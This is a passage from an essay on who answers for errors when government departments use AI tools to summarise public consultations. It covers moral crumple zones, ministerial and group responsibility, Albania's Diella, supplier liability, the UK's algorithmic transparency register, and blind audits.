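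### Moral crumple zones

A forum that can't fairly blame anyone may blame someone anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

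One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators thought it had closed because an indicator light on the control panel had gone out. The light going out meant only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the panel had misled the operators.

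A signature on an AI summary can work in much the same way. A clear and plausible summary gives its reader no more sign of a missing objection than the operators had of an open valve. When residents complain, the department can point to the official who approved the summary, and the tool stays in use.

Not every official who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone. The South African officials whom the department suspended could have checked their references, so they had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. It may still be unfair that only they were disciplined, since the people above them had not checked either. To judge whether someone is in a moral crumple zone, an inquiry has to establish how much blame they received and how much control they had, and compare the two.

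John Danaher has suggested why the pressure to find a culprit is so strong. He argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm want somebody to deserve punishment for it, and will still want this when a machine is the main cause. If he is right, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones will tend to appear together.

### Tracing blame to the choice to use the tool

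Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. By the same reasoning, the manager who introduced a consultation tool without finding out whether it loses rare points could be to blame for the lost objection, even though they never saw the summary. Deborah Johnson makes a related argument in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that if a responsibility gap appears, it will be because people chose to design and use machines in a way that left one.

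Robert Sparrow considered a similar reply in *Killer Robots* (2007), about a military officer who sends out an autonomous weapon knowing that it might attack the wrong target. He answered that the more the weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for what it selects.

This answer is less convincing for consultations, because a department only needs to know that this kind of tool might lose points that few people raise, not foresee the exact error. Departments do know this, which is why CAT has its list of golden insights. A manager who bought a tool without asking about such points could hardly call the loss unforeseeable.

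However, tracing can identify fault only where someone chose carelessly. Suppose the department had tested the tool on rare points and had the official read a good random sample of comments. Both could still miss the neighbourhood's concern, and then there might be nobody to blame, because everyone had taken reasonable care. But careful human analysts also miss objections, and people don't usually think this leaves a gap in public responsibility. It seems better to call such an oversight bad luck, provided the department really did take the care it claims.

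### Answering without being to blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard thinks people who believe in one look for a single kind of responsibility and overlook others. We can ask someone to explain a harm, expect them to prevent it next time, or consider what it reveals about their priorities, all without proving that they deserve punishment. Tigard also suggests that some of these practices can extend to machines, for example when engineers correct a system that has caused harm.

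Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci draw similar distinctions in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but conclude that there are several gaps to address. One is in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. Another is in public accountability, where citizens cannot get an explanation of what a public body did. A department can have either gap without the other. If it took every reasonable precaution and kept good records, there may be nobody to blame for a lost objection, but the department may still be able to explain fully how it was lost. If it kept no records, somebody may well have been careless, but no forum will be able to find out who.

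Tigard is right that someone must still answer for a decision even when there is no culprit. But an official who merely signed what they were given cannot answer residents' questions usefully. To prevent this, a department has to decide before the consultation who will be able to explain the tool's output and what records they will need to keep. Residents may also want their bus service restored, which will take more than an explanation.

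### Responsibility that comes with an office

The first premise is about blame, but some responsibilities do not depend on it. In the UK, ministers must account to Parliament for what their departments do, including mistakes they knew nothing about. They take on this duty when they accept the office.

The classic statement of ministerial responsibility followed the Crichel Down affair, in which officials mishandled the disposal of farmland the government had taken before the Second World War. The agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned in 1954. The home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, then told Parliament that ministers must defend officials who carried out their orders or policies, and accept responsibility for an official's minor mistakes. They need not defend serious misconduct they did not know about, but they must still tell Parliament what went wrong. The duty to explain is therefore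 much wider than any duty to resign.

Critics can fairly object that ministers often keep their jobs while officials lose theirs. In 2020, after the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of Ofqual resigned and Johnson removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but the education secretary stayed in office for another year.

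Yet the same case shows why responsibility of office is useful. Within days, the government had abandoned the algorithm's grades and gone back to the teachers', which no official who had worked on the algorithm had the authority to do. In the transit case, too, the minister is the person who can reopen the plan. Because the minister has that power, it makes sense to expect them to explain the error and correct it, even if they could not have known about it.

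This reasoning does not extend to the official who signed the summary. A minister who takes office accepts a duty to answer for other people's mistakes, but also gains authority over staff, budgets and policy. A department that makes an analyst "finally responsible" for a tool's output gives them a similar duty with very little of the authority. If the department wants analysts to take on that duty, it should at least give them the authority to delay publication and to demand better evidence from the supplier.

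### Holding the department responsible as a group

Some philosophers think an organisation can itself be responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that it is appropriate to hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and can control which one it takes. A government department seems to meet these conditions, since it can gather and discuss evidence about a tool, then adopt or reject the tool.

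List and Pettit show that a group's choice can differ from the sum of its members' choices. Suppose three officials are deciding whether to publish a summary, and all agree to publish only if the list of themes is complete and the tool has sorted the comments correctly.

| | Themes complete? | Comments sorted correctly? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
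| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the department votes on each condition separately, both conditions pass and the department publishes the summary, even though two of the three officials, B and C, think it should not. When the summary turns out to be wrong, B and C can truthfully say they opposed publishing it. The decision to publish came from the department's procedure.

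One objection is that a department cannot suffer for its mistakes. If a court orders it to pay costs, taxpayers pay them. Thompson would add that blaming the department lets the individuals in it escape blame. But a department can be made to change its procedures, and it will still exist after the people who chose the tool have moved to other jobs. Blaming the department also does not rule out blaming its members. If a senior official designed the voting procedure and knew that it could produce this result, a forum can criticise both the official and the department.

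Group responsibility therefore fills part of the gap by covering failures that arise from how an organisation combines many people's work. These failures are common when one team picks the tool, a second reviews the themes and a third writes the advice. But a department, like a person, can take every reasonable precaution and still miss something, and it is not at fault when that happens.

### Could a tool be responsible? Albania's Diella

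List has also questioned the third premise, that nobody can meaningfully blame or punish a tool. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List points out that companies are not human, yet the law holds them responsible. An AI system that could make moral judgements and act on them might one day qualify as responsible too. Until then, List suggests, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody has accepted liability for them.

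Albania has come closest to giving a tool a public office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". But DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not among the 16 ministers the president approved. Instead, Article 2 of the president's earlier decree appointing Rama made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*.

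Rama relied on this arrangement when he played a video of Diella's avatar in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him saying that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, so it would use his speaking time. In the video, the avatar told MPs that it was "constitutional".

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministry without a constitutional basis. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) gives the text of the court's announcement. The court held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that using AI cannot change who is responsible and accountable for exercising them.

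The court gave its full reasons in November. In the passages quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it described the virtual minister as a computer program with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. The virtual minister was also not a ministry, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. The disputed provisions legally affected only the prime minister.

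So Rama remained legally answerable, and no responsibility passed from him to Diella, which never held any. The court decided that it had no power to review the decrees, partly because Diella was not an official whose appointment it could examine, so the ruling did not endorse the arrangement. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional. Calling a program a minister had attracted a legal challenge, but the court did not rule on whether the president should have included it in the decrees.

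Legal responsibility for Diella also did not guarantee control over it or knowledge of how it worked. A month after Diella's appointment, DW reported that the government had given no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it. Parliament can ask Rama about one of Diella's recommendations, but he can answer well only if someone on his staff understands how the system reached it.

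More capable models may give much better explanations than Diella could in 2025, which would help a forum question them but not impose consequences on them. The government could switch Diella off or rewrite its instructions, which might prevent another error but would not penalise the program in any ordinary sense. A forum can penalise a company, even though a company has no feelings, by taking away its money or its licence, because the people who run it care about losing them. A tool has nothing comparable to lose, so the third premise is sound for now.

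### The supplier's share

Responsibility was easy to assign in Diella's case because the decree named a single person. When a department buys a tool, the contract usually divides responsibility, and the residents who lose their bus have no say in the contract.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the large companies that develop AI have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use it. Those organisations often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee concluded that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with those best able to prevent it.

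The committee proposes an AI Bill with duties for everyone in the supply chain. In a summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it explains that existing UK law applies mainly when an organisation puts a system to use, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. Under the proposed law, companies would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with stricter duties for more serious risks and different duties for different roles. A single regulator would enforce these duties. The committee also rejected the idea that having a human in the loop is enough to make human involvement meaningful.

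Consultation tools might not gain much from this. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wants lighter rules for low-risk uses, such as simple administrative tasks. A supplier could describe sorting comments as one of these tasks. Residents could reply that losing an immigrant neighbourhood's objections is a form of discrimination. The Bill would need to settle which description is right, or leave it to the regulator.

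The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes a more favourable view of the existing law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement starts from the position that AI has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. Liability therefore has to fall on people or organisations, and members of a supply chain allocate it between themselves mainly, and often only, by contract. The taskforce expects commercial negotiations, not courts, to settle the most important liability questions for many suppliers and customers, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*.

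The taskforce says the parties to a contract can divide liability as they like, and the committee complains that the stronger party uses this freedom to protect itself. Both can be correct, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ more importantly on whether people outside the contract have enough protection, and the residents' prospects of such protection look poor.

Suppose the residents sued the supplier for the extra cost of getting to work. According to the taskforce's draft, quoted by Pinsent Masons, English law imposes no liability for purely economic harm without a "special relationship", in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. The residents have probably never heard of the supplier. They would also have to show that they would have kept their bus but for the error, and the minister might have cut the route even with a perfect summary. The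 law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that this "but for" test still applies when nobody can discover why an AI system produced its output.

The department has more to worry about. According to *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that an organisation cannot automatically avoid responsibility for a chatbot's false statements, for instance if it adopts them as its own. Signing off a text is a clear way of adopting it, so sign-off may increase the department's responsibility even where the supplier caused the error.

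Government departments, however, have some control over the terms on which they buy AI tools. Norhashim (2026) observes in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report of a discussion at AI Singapore, that developers may try to limit their liability for how others use their models, but that the organisations using them also try to minimise their own responsibility. A large department can refuse a contract that excludes liability for known faults, or insist on seeing test results before it pays. If it accepts poor terms because the tool is cheap, it should answer for that choice.

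Public teams built Consult and CAT, which complicates matters further. As suppliers, these teams already answer to Parliament through their ministers, and they have published a good deal about their tools' errors. But they build on language models they did not train, so part of the supplier's responsibility may still lie with a company that has no direct dealings with the public. That company cannot test its model on every consultation, but it can tell its customers what the model tends to get wrong. The team building the consultation tool can then test whether it loses objections.

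The government's response to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, a second parliamentary committee, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had taken up the subject. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's rules on AI safety and suggests that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. The report mainly concerns the most advanced models, but such a duty could also apply to the companies that supply the models used in consultation tools.

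### Who should answer for the dropped objection

These arguments suggest dividing responsibility for the transit summary into three parts. Blame should depend on what each person knew, controlled and could have done. The duty to explain should come with a person's office, even if they did nothing wrong. The duty to put things right should fall on whoever has the power to do so. The tool bears none of these responsibilities, although a forum will want to know exactly what it did.

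Shares of responsibility do not have to add up to a fixed total. An official who signed without looking is just as careless even if the supplier concealed a known weakness. Compensation does have a fixed total, because there is only one loss to pay for.

How much blame each person deserves depends on facts that the signature does not record. If the official could have checked the responses and did not, they deserve a good part of the blame. If they had no real chance to check, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the review that way. If everyone took reasonable care and the objection was lost by bad luck, nobody deserves blame. This is tolerable because the department still has a duty to explain what happened, and the minister should still reconsider the route.

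Some parts of the division remain contested, and the table marks them:

- The Joint Committee wants suppliers to answer to a public regulator, while the taskforce thinks that existing law is adequate. The residents' weak position in court supports the committee.
- List and Pettit would blame the department as a body, and Thompson would look for the individuals. A forum can do both.
- Analysts and facilitators usually answer to whoever employs them. Making them answer directly to participants would give the public a better explanation, but might also expose junior staff to blame for decisions that others made.
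- Some people would hold the official responsible for the omission itself because they signed the summary. This is fair only if a careful check could have found it.
- People also disagree about whether a minister should resign over an error they could not have known about. Maxwell Fyfe's account requires an explanation, and it is hard to see what a resignation would add.

| | What they control | What they should answer for | To which forum |
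|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the tool produces and merges themes; how thoroughly they test it | Failing to test for lost minority points, or to warn customers about them | The commissioning body, under the contract; Parliament through a minister, if a public team built the tool; a public regulator (**contested**) |
| Commissioning body (the department) | The choice of tool, the contract, the review procedure, staff time and records | Using a tool without adequate tests; giving reviewers too little time or access; blame as a body, in addition to its members (**contested**) | Courts, auditors, the ombudsman and Parliament |
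| Analyst, or facilitator in a mini-public | The number of themes they request, the responses they read and the doubts they report | Carrying out the agreed checks carefully and passing on any concerns | Their manager or the commissioning body; the participants directly (**contested**) |
| Signing official | Whether to sign, refuse, or state what they could not check | The care they took and the accuracy of their assurance; the omission itself, even if a careful check would have missed it (**contested**) | Their superiors; a parliamentary committee, on the minister's behalf |
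| Minister | The final plan, the department's priorities and whether to reopen the decision | The decision, a full explanation of the error and a remedy; resignation over an error they could not have known about (**contested**) | Parliament and voters; the courts, on whether the decision was lawful |

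## Institutional checks on the use of AI

An official who overlooks a missing objection will probably overlook it again on a second reading. To find such errors, a department needs checks that do not depend on the official's attention. It can test the tool and the review procedure before adopting them, publish information about the tool, keep records of each run, and let independent people examine a sample of the results. Each check strengthens control, knowledge or answerability, but none strengthens all three.

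### Justifying a tool before adopting it

Green surveyed 41 policies and found little evidence that human oversight works. Green therefore proposes moving the main check from the reviewer to the institution. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would have to publish its case for doing so, with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved the case.

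The agency would first ask whether an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the answer depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the specific task, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development.

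| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm does most or all of the work | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Consultation analysis involves tasks that require different amounts of discretion. A well-tested tool could do nearly all the work of identifying which comments mention bus fares, because this requires little discretion. Much more is needed to decide whether a worry shared by 200 residents deserves its own theme. CAT's procedure roughly follows this division, since officials must review the themes but need not check the mapping of comments to themes.

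The demand for openness is harder to meet. Consult's code is public, but the tool runs on a closed model, and DSIT lists the model's opacity among the tool's risks. Read strictly, Green's criterion would count against every tool built on a closed model. That seems too strict for sorting comments, because anyone who has the comments can check the results without knowing how a company trained the model.

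The agency would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm. Green wants experiments that test people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople to find problems quickly, and then with the practitioners who would use it. In 2022 Green found no policy that required such tests before adoption. The agency would also need a plan to monitor this oversight after adoption, for example by tracking when people override the algorithm.

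To test officials' review of a consultation tool's output, a department could delete ten themes from a finished list, give officials the list and a sample of responses, and count how many of the ten they restore. If they restored only two, the department could not claim their review as a safeguard and would have to improve the review or give up the tool. The evaluations of Consult and CAT instead measured how often officials changed the tools' output.

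The tests strengthen knowledge, and requiring approval adds control because somebody can refuse the tool before it affects anyone. Publishing the case for the tool makes senior people more answerable. Green expects that debate after a failure would then focus more on why they adopted the tool and less on whether the operator was careful.

### Cost, delay and public interest

For the approval stage, Green would adapt procedures that already exist. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. They must first publish reports on its uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure that they follow for regulations. (A department that consulted the public about a tool for reading consultation responses would do well to read those responses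 by hand.)

These checks cost money. Experiments take officials' time, and a small council may have nobody who can design one. Green does not estimate the cost, but would limit the requirement to high-stakes uses and notes that experiments with laypeople on online platforms are quick. Online workers seem more prone to automation bias than experts doing familiar work, so such experiments may be misleading here, but they could still expose a bad design early. Departments that share a tool could also share the cost of testing it. One good experiment on Consult could serve every department that uses it, provided their officials review its output in the same way.

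A drawback of limiting checks to high-stakes uses is that somebody has to decide which uses qualify. A department in a hurry will be inclined to classify comment-sorting as routine.

Delay is a more serious problem for language models than for the risk scores that Green mostly had in mind. The Department for Transport upgraded CAT's models during its pilots. If every upgrade needed new approval, departments would either keep using old models or ignore the rule. Green's plan for monitoring does not settle when a changed tool needs new approval. A workable compromise would be to approve the use and the review procedure once, repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and seek approval again only if the results get worse.

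Weak public interest is the hardest objection to answer. Few residents will spend an evening at a council meeting about software that sorts comments, and Green concedes that robust public participation in this area "remains an open challenge". Elected members can decide even if no one attends, but their approval adds little unless someone has tested the software first. They may approve the case without examining it, as South Africa's Cabinet did with two policies that contained false references.

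### The UK's register of algorithmic tools

UK central government has a more modest requirement, which is to publish a record of each tool. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for these records. Public bodies have used it since 2022, and the government made it mandatory for departments in February 2024.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers departments and those of their agencies that serve the public. A tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision-making process that affects the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. The policy's examples include a tool that summarises consultation submissions for decision-makers, so Consult and CAT are clearly the kind of tool it is meant to cover.

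Several other uses fall outside the requirement. It applies only from the pilot stage onwards, so a proof of concept does not need a record. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport has run one in which language models analysed responses to a public consultation, according to *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, Parallel Parliament's copy of a ministerial answer. A civil servant's occasional use of a general-purpose assistant, such as asking Copilot to summarise a meeting, does not need a record either. By the same reasoning, an official who polished a draft policy with ChatGPT, as in South Africa, would probably not need to record it. The government recommends the standard to councils but does not require them to follow it.

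Departments may also leave out whatever they could withhold under freedom of information law. The policy warns them against citing commercial secrecy too freely, and advises them to tell suppliers about the standard when they invite bids. The National Archives, which the policy names as a body that has to comply, refused to name the AI tools it uses in reply to a freedom of information request, saying that this would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime.

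By December 2026 the register held 161 records. KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government’s New AI Tools Use Large Language Models*, a count by the technology company's news desk, found that public bodies had added 23 in 2024, 100 in 2025 and 38 in 2026. Only 13 records came from local authorities. Four of these were for language-model tools, but none was for PlanAI, which several councils have tried on local plans.

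The fall from 100 new records to 38 could mean that departments have cleared their backlog or that they are falling behind. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows how many tools there are. In February 2026, Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told an MP that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Parallel Parliament also reproduces his answer from eleven days earlier, when another MP asked whether the government keeps a register of AI systems and he pointed to the ATRS. Each organisation identifies its own eligible tools, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), so any tool it overlooks will not appear.

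The ATRS is government policy, not law. Murray explained that the government enforces it through spending controls, under which a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for an eligible tool. This gives the finance officials who approve the budget some control. But a team can fail to keep this commitment once it has the money, and a team that adapts software it already has may never need to ask for any. The guidance page *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* also allows a department to comply by showing how it plans to publish.

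### Consult's entry in the register

DSIT published Consult's record in May 2025. The record describes each step of the analysis, identifies the model as GPT-4o and names the open-source package that runs the steps. It also includes unflattering results from the early test against two policy advisers. A parliamentary committee could base useful questions on these details.

The committee could use Consult's record to find out whom to contact, but only in part. The record lists the senior responsible owner as the Director of the Incubator for AI. It gives the post rather than a name, so it stays correct when the director changes. The entry for external supplier involvement is "No", which is accurate if the question is who built Consult, but the tool runs on an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts. A reader who wants to know who else might share responsibility for an error has to look further down,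 under the model's details.

The record is also out of date. It lists Consult as being in the pre-deployment phase, with a limited number of test users, although departments have now used the tool on dozens of live consultations. A reader cannot tell from it whether Consult still uses GPT-4o.

For people who respond to consultations, the main limitation of the ATRS is that each tool has one record, however many times departments use it. If Consult had sorted the comments on the transit plan, the residents could have learned from its record how the tool works in general, but not which themes it proposed for their consultation, who reviewed them or what the reviewers changed. The record also does not show whether Consult keeps a log of reviewers' edits, or whether the advisers in the test had seen the tool's answers before giving their own.

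In June 2025 another DSIT minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that the transparency requirement came "with contestability mechanisms for appeals and redress" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). Consult has no such mechanism. The register therefore helps somewhat with answerability, because a forum can learn from it that a tool exists and which office owns it, but it gives respondents no control over the result.

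### Evaluations, owners and logs

Outsiders can learn more from a published evaluation than from a register entry, because they can examine the method as well as the result. The evaluations of Consult, for example, are detailed enough to show that reviewers started from the tool's own ticks. But the evaluations are weaker evidence because the teams that built the tools also ran or commissioned them, and chose which consultations to evaluate. Choosing the next few consultations at random would make the results a better guide to how the tools perform on the rest.

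The choice of test material also matters. According to DSIT's record, the Incubator tested theme generation on synthetic data. It generated responses from imaginary people on themes that the testers already knew. This lets testers count missing themes exactly, which is very difficult with real responses. But synthetic responses may be clearer than real ones, and they are unlikely to contain a point that nobody at the Incubator had thought of.

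Naming an owner strengthens accountability if that person is responsible for the decision being questioned. Consult's owner can explain the tool, but not why a transport department gave its official an hour to review the summary, so each use of the tool needs an owner as well. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, keeps an internal register of its AI uses with an accountable owner for each, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet publicly names an individual as its accountable official, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*. Consultations would be best served by combining the two approaches, with each published consultation report naming the official accountable for that use of AI.

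An owner without records cannot explain what went wrong. To reconstruct how an objection disappeared, a department needs the model version, the prompts, the original responses, the list of themes before and after officials edited it, and the name of whoever made each edit. With these, an investigator could establish whether the tool had proposed "loss of bus access" as a theme and an official had merged it into "community impact", or the tool had never proposed it. The department would talk to the official in the first case and test the tool in the second. Logs therefore strengthen knowledge, mostly after the event, and make answerability fairer because they show what each person contributed.

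Consult also generates a reason for each theme it assigns. These reasons are at least produced during the analysis, but they are model output and may not describe what led to the choice of theme. They therefore cannot replace notes like those CAT's users write.

Government departments differ in how they check AI output. The Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament in 2025 that it makes sure the outputs of its generative AI tools can be traced back (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). A freedom of information request revealed that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). If a false reference appeared in one of its policies, the ministry might have to ask its staff which AI tools they had used, as South Africa's communications department did.

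Logs also have drawbacks. Consultation responses often contain personal data, so a department cannot keep every prompt forever. If the log also records how long each reviewer spent, a manager can spot a theme list that somebody approved in 30 seconds, but staff who know this may leave the page open for longer.

### How a blind audit works

Logs help explain errors that somebody has already found. A department can run a blind audit to estimate how many errors remain undetected.

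After the tool has processed all the responses, someone outside the project draws a random sample of them. Independent coders record what each sampled response says, without seeing the tool's output. Another person compares the coders' records with the tool's output, preferably without knowing which is which, and decides which differences are serious errors.

The auditors have to define "serious" in advance. Ordinary disagreements over labels are too common to count, as the two policy advisers in DSIT's test showed. The auditors might instead reserve the term for cases where a response's main objection appears nowhere in the material that goes to the minister.

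Suppose the coders examine n responses and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 responses contains no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the tool's rate of serious errors is about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of that size would contain no serious errors less than 5% of the time. With only 100 responses and no serious errors, the bound is 3%. One serious error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

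The total number of responses hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. A clean sample of 300 supports almost the same conclusion whether it is drawn from 10,000 responses or 150,000. If two coders each spend two minutes per response, reading the sample takes 20 hours of staff time, compared with about 640 hours to check every label in the driving-test consultation.

### Why a small blind sample is better evidence than a full review

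Reading 300 responses can be more informative than approving all 10,000. In the earlier example of an improving tool, the better tool made 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, but the department's records would show only the 20 that the reviewer corrected, implying an error rate of 0.2% when the true rate was 2%. If the coders recognised every error, a blind audit of 300 outputs would find about six on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%.

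Multiplying the corrections by ten would give the right answer only if the department already knew its reviewer's detection rate. That rate will also differ between kinds of error, and may be close to zero for omissions, which leave nothing on the screen to correct. The coders in a blind audit are better able to find errors because they read the response before anyone suggests what it says.

Coders also make mistakes. If they recognised only half of the serious errors, finding none in a sample of 300 would support an upper bound of about 2% on the serious error rate. If they tended to misread the same responses as the tool, perhaps those in poor English, the audit would miss those errors. An audit result applies only to the consultation, model and list of themes that the coders examined, so a department that changes the model needs a new audit. A department can no longer rely on the 3/n rule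 if it keeps drawing samples until the coders find no serious errors in one.

An audit by itself strengthens only knowledge, but it also strengthens control if the department decides beforehand how many serious errors would make it redo the analysis, and waits for the result before sending the summary to the minister.

### Harm to a small group

A low average error rate can conceal a high rate for some people. In the transit case, a sample of 300 would contain about six of the 200 residents' comments, so the audit would almost certainly reveal that the summary had left out their point entirely. Partial losses are harder to find. An error rate just under 1% still allows almost 100 serious errors among 10,000 comments. If the tool often misread comments by people writing in a second language, nearly all of those errors could fall on the one neighbourhood, and about half of its residents' comments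 would be lost. If the tool lost a quarter of their comments and made no other serious errors, the audit would have a 22% chance of finding no serious errors.

Sampling is even more likely to miss very rare points. A sample of 300 would include no comments from a group of 20 people about 55% of the time.

The remedy is to sample small groups separately. The transport department could use postcodes to pick out the neighbourhood's comments, and the coders could read all 200. But the department would first have to think of checking that neighbourhood, and many consultations do not collect the information needed to identify such groups. Auditors could also take extra samples of responses whose points are likely to have been lost, such as translated responses and those that the tool labelled "Other".

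### Outside auditors

A department can run a blind audit itself, but it then decides what to do with an embarrassing result. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, does not have that conflict of interest. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) surveyed government bodies and found that 37% of those that replied had deployed AI, while 21% had a strategy for it. A lack of skills was a barrier for 70%, which suggests that many bodies would struggle to audit their own tools.

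In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned senior civil servants, including the heads of DSIT and the Cabinet Office's civil service, about the audit office's report. This is close to accountability as Bovens defines it. But the subject was AI across government, and a survey that broad cannot establish whether a particular consultation summary was fair. If the audit office ran blind audits on a few consultations each year, departments would have a reason to be careful with all of them because they would not know in advance which ones it would pick.

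The UK government is also trying to develop private auditing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government has formed a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to build trust in AI and support economic growth. Private auditors could provide skills that departments lack. Whether they strengthen accountability will depend on who pays them and whether they must publish their findings.

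### Critics of opaque public-sector AI

Campaigners think these arrangements leave the public largely uninformed. In September 2026 Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, published a paper by Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, a human rights researcher at Oxford, with forewords by three MPs from different parties. The organisation's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* summarises the paper's conclusion that public-sector adoption of AI is "opaque, unaccountable" and serves large technology companies more than the public. The paper describes AI systems that can make and carry out policy unseen, and finds little sign that developers take account of data protection, equality and human rights law.

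Open Rights Group puts the UK public sector's AI contracts at about 1,500, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. The register has far fewer records, at 161, but the two counts are not directly comparable because some contracts will be for computing capacity or for tools outside the ATRS, and some registered tools, like Consult, have no supplier contract for the tool itself.

A public team built Consult, published its code and reported its errors, so it does not fit the critics' description very well. Their worry about dependence on a few American companies still applies to it. KBY Technologies counted 58 records of language-model tools, of which 33 list an OpenAI model and eight do not list the model's maker.

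Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* makes a related complaint, that the public cannot see how "black box" models store and process personal information, whether a government builds its tools or buys them. In its record for Consult, DSIT states that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see consultation data or use it for training. The record does not mention any outside check, so the public has to take this on trust.

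Open Rights Group also argues that a court ruling against one AI system cannot address systemic problems with the technology, or the way its use contributes to wider harm to society. Courts normally become involved only after someone has suffered harm and can show it, which supports Green's case for checks before adoption. Victoria Collins, one of the MPs who wrote forewords, argues that the burden of identifying and challenging harmful systems must not fall on individual members of the public. In the transit case, much of that burden would still fall on the residents, who would have to discover that the department had used a tool, find its record, obtain the other 9,800 comments and work out where their own had gone.

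## Checks by the participants themselves

The residents in the transit case would have had much less to investigate if the department had shown them the summary before the minister read it. They knew what they had written, and they had more reason than any official to look for it in the summary.

### Why participants should be a forum

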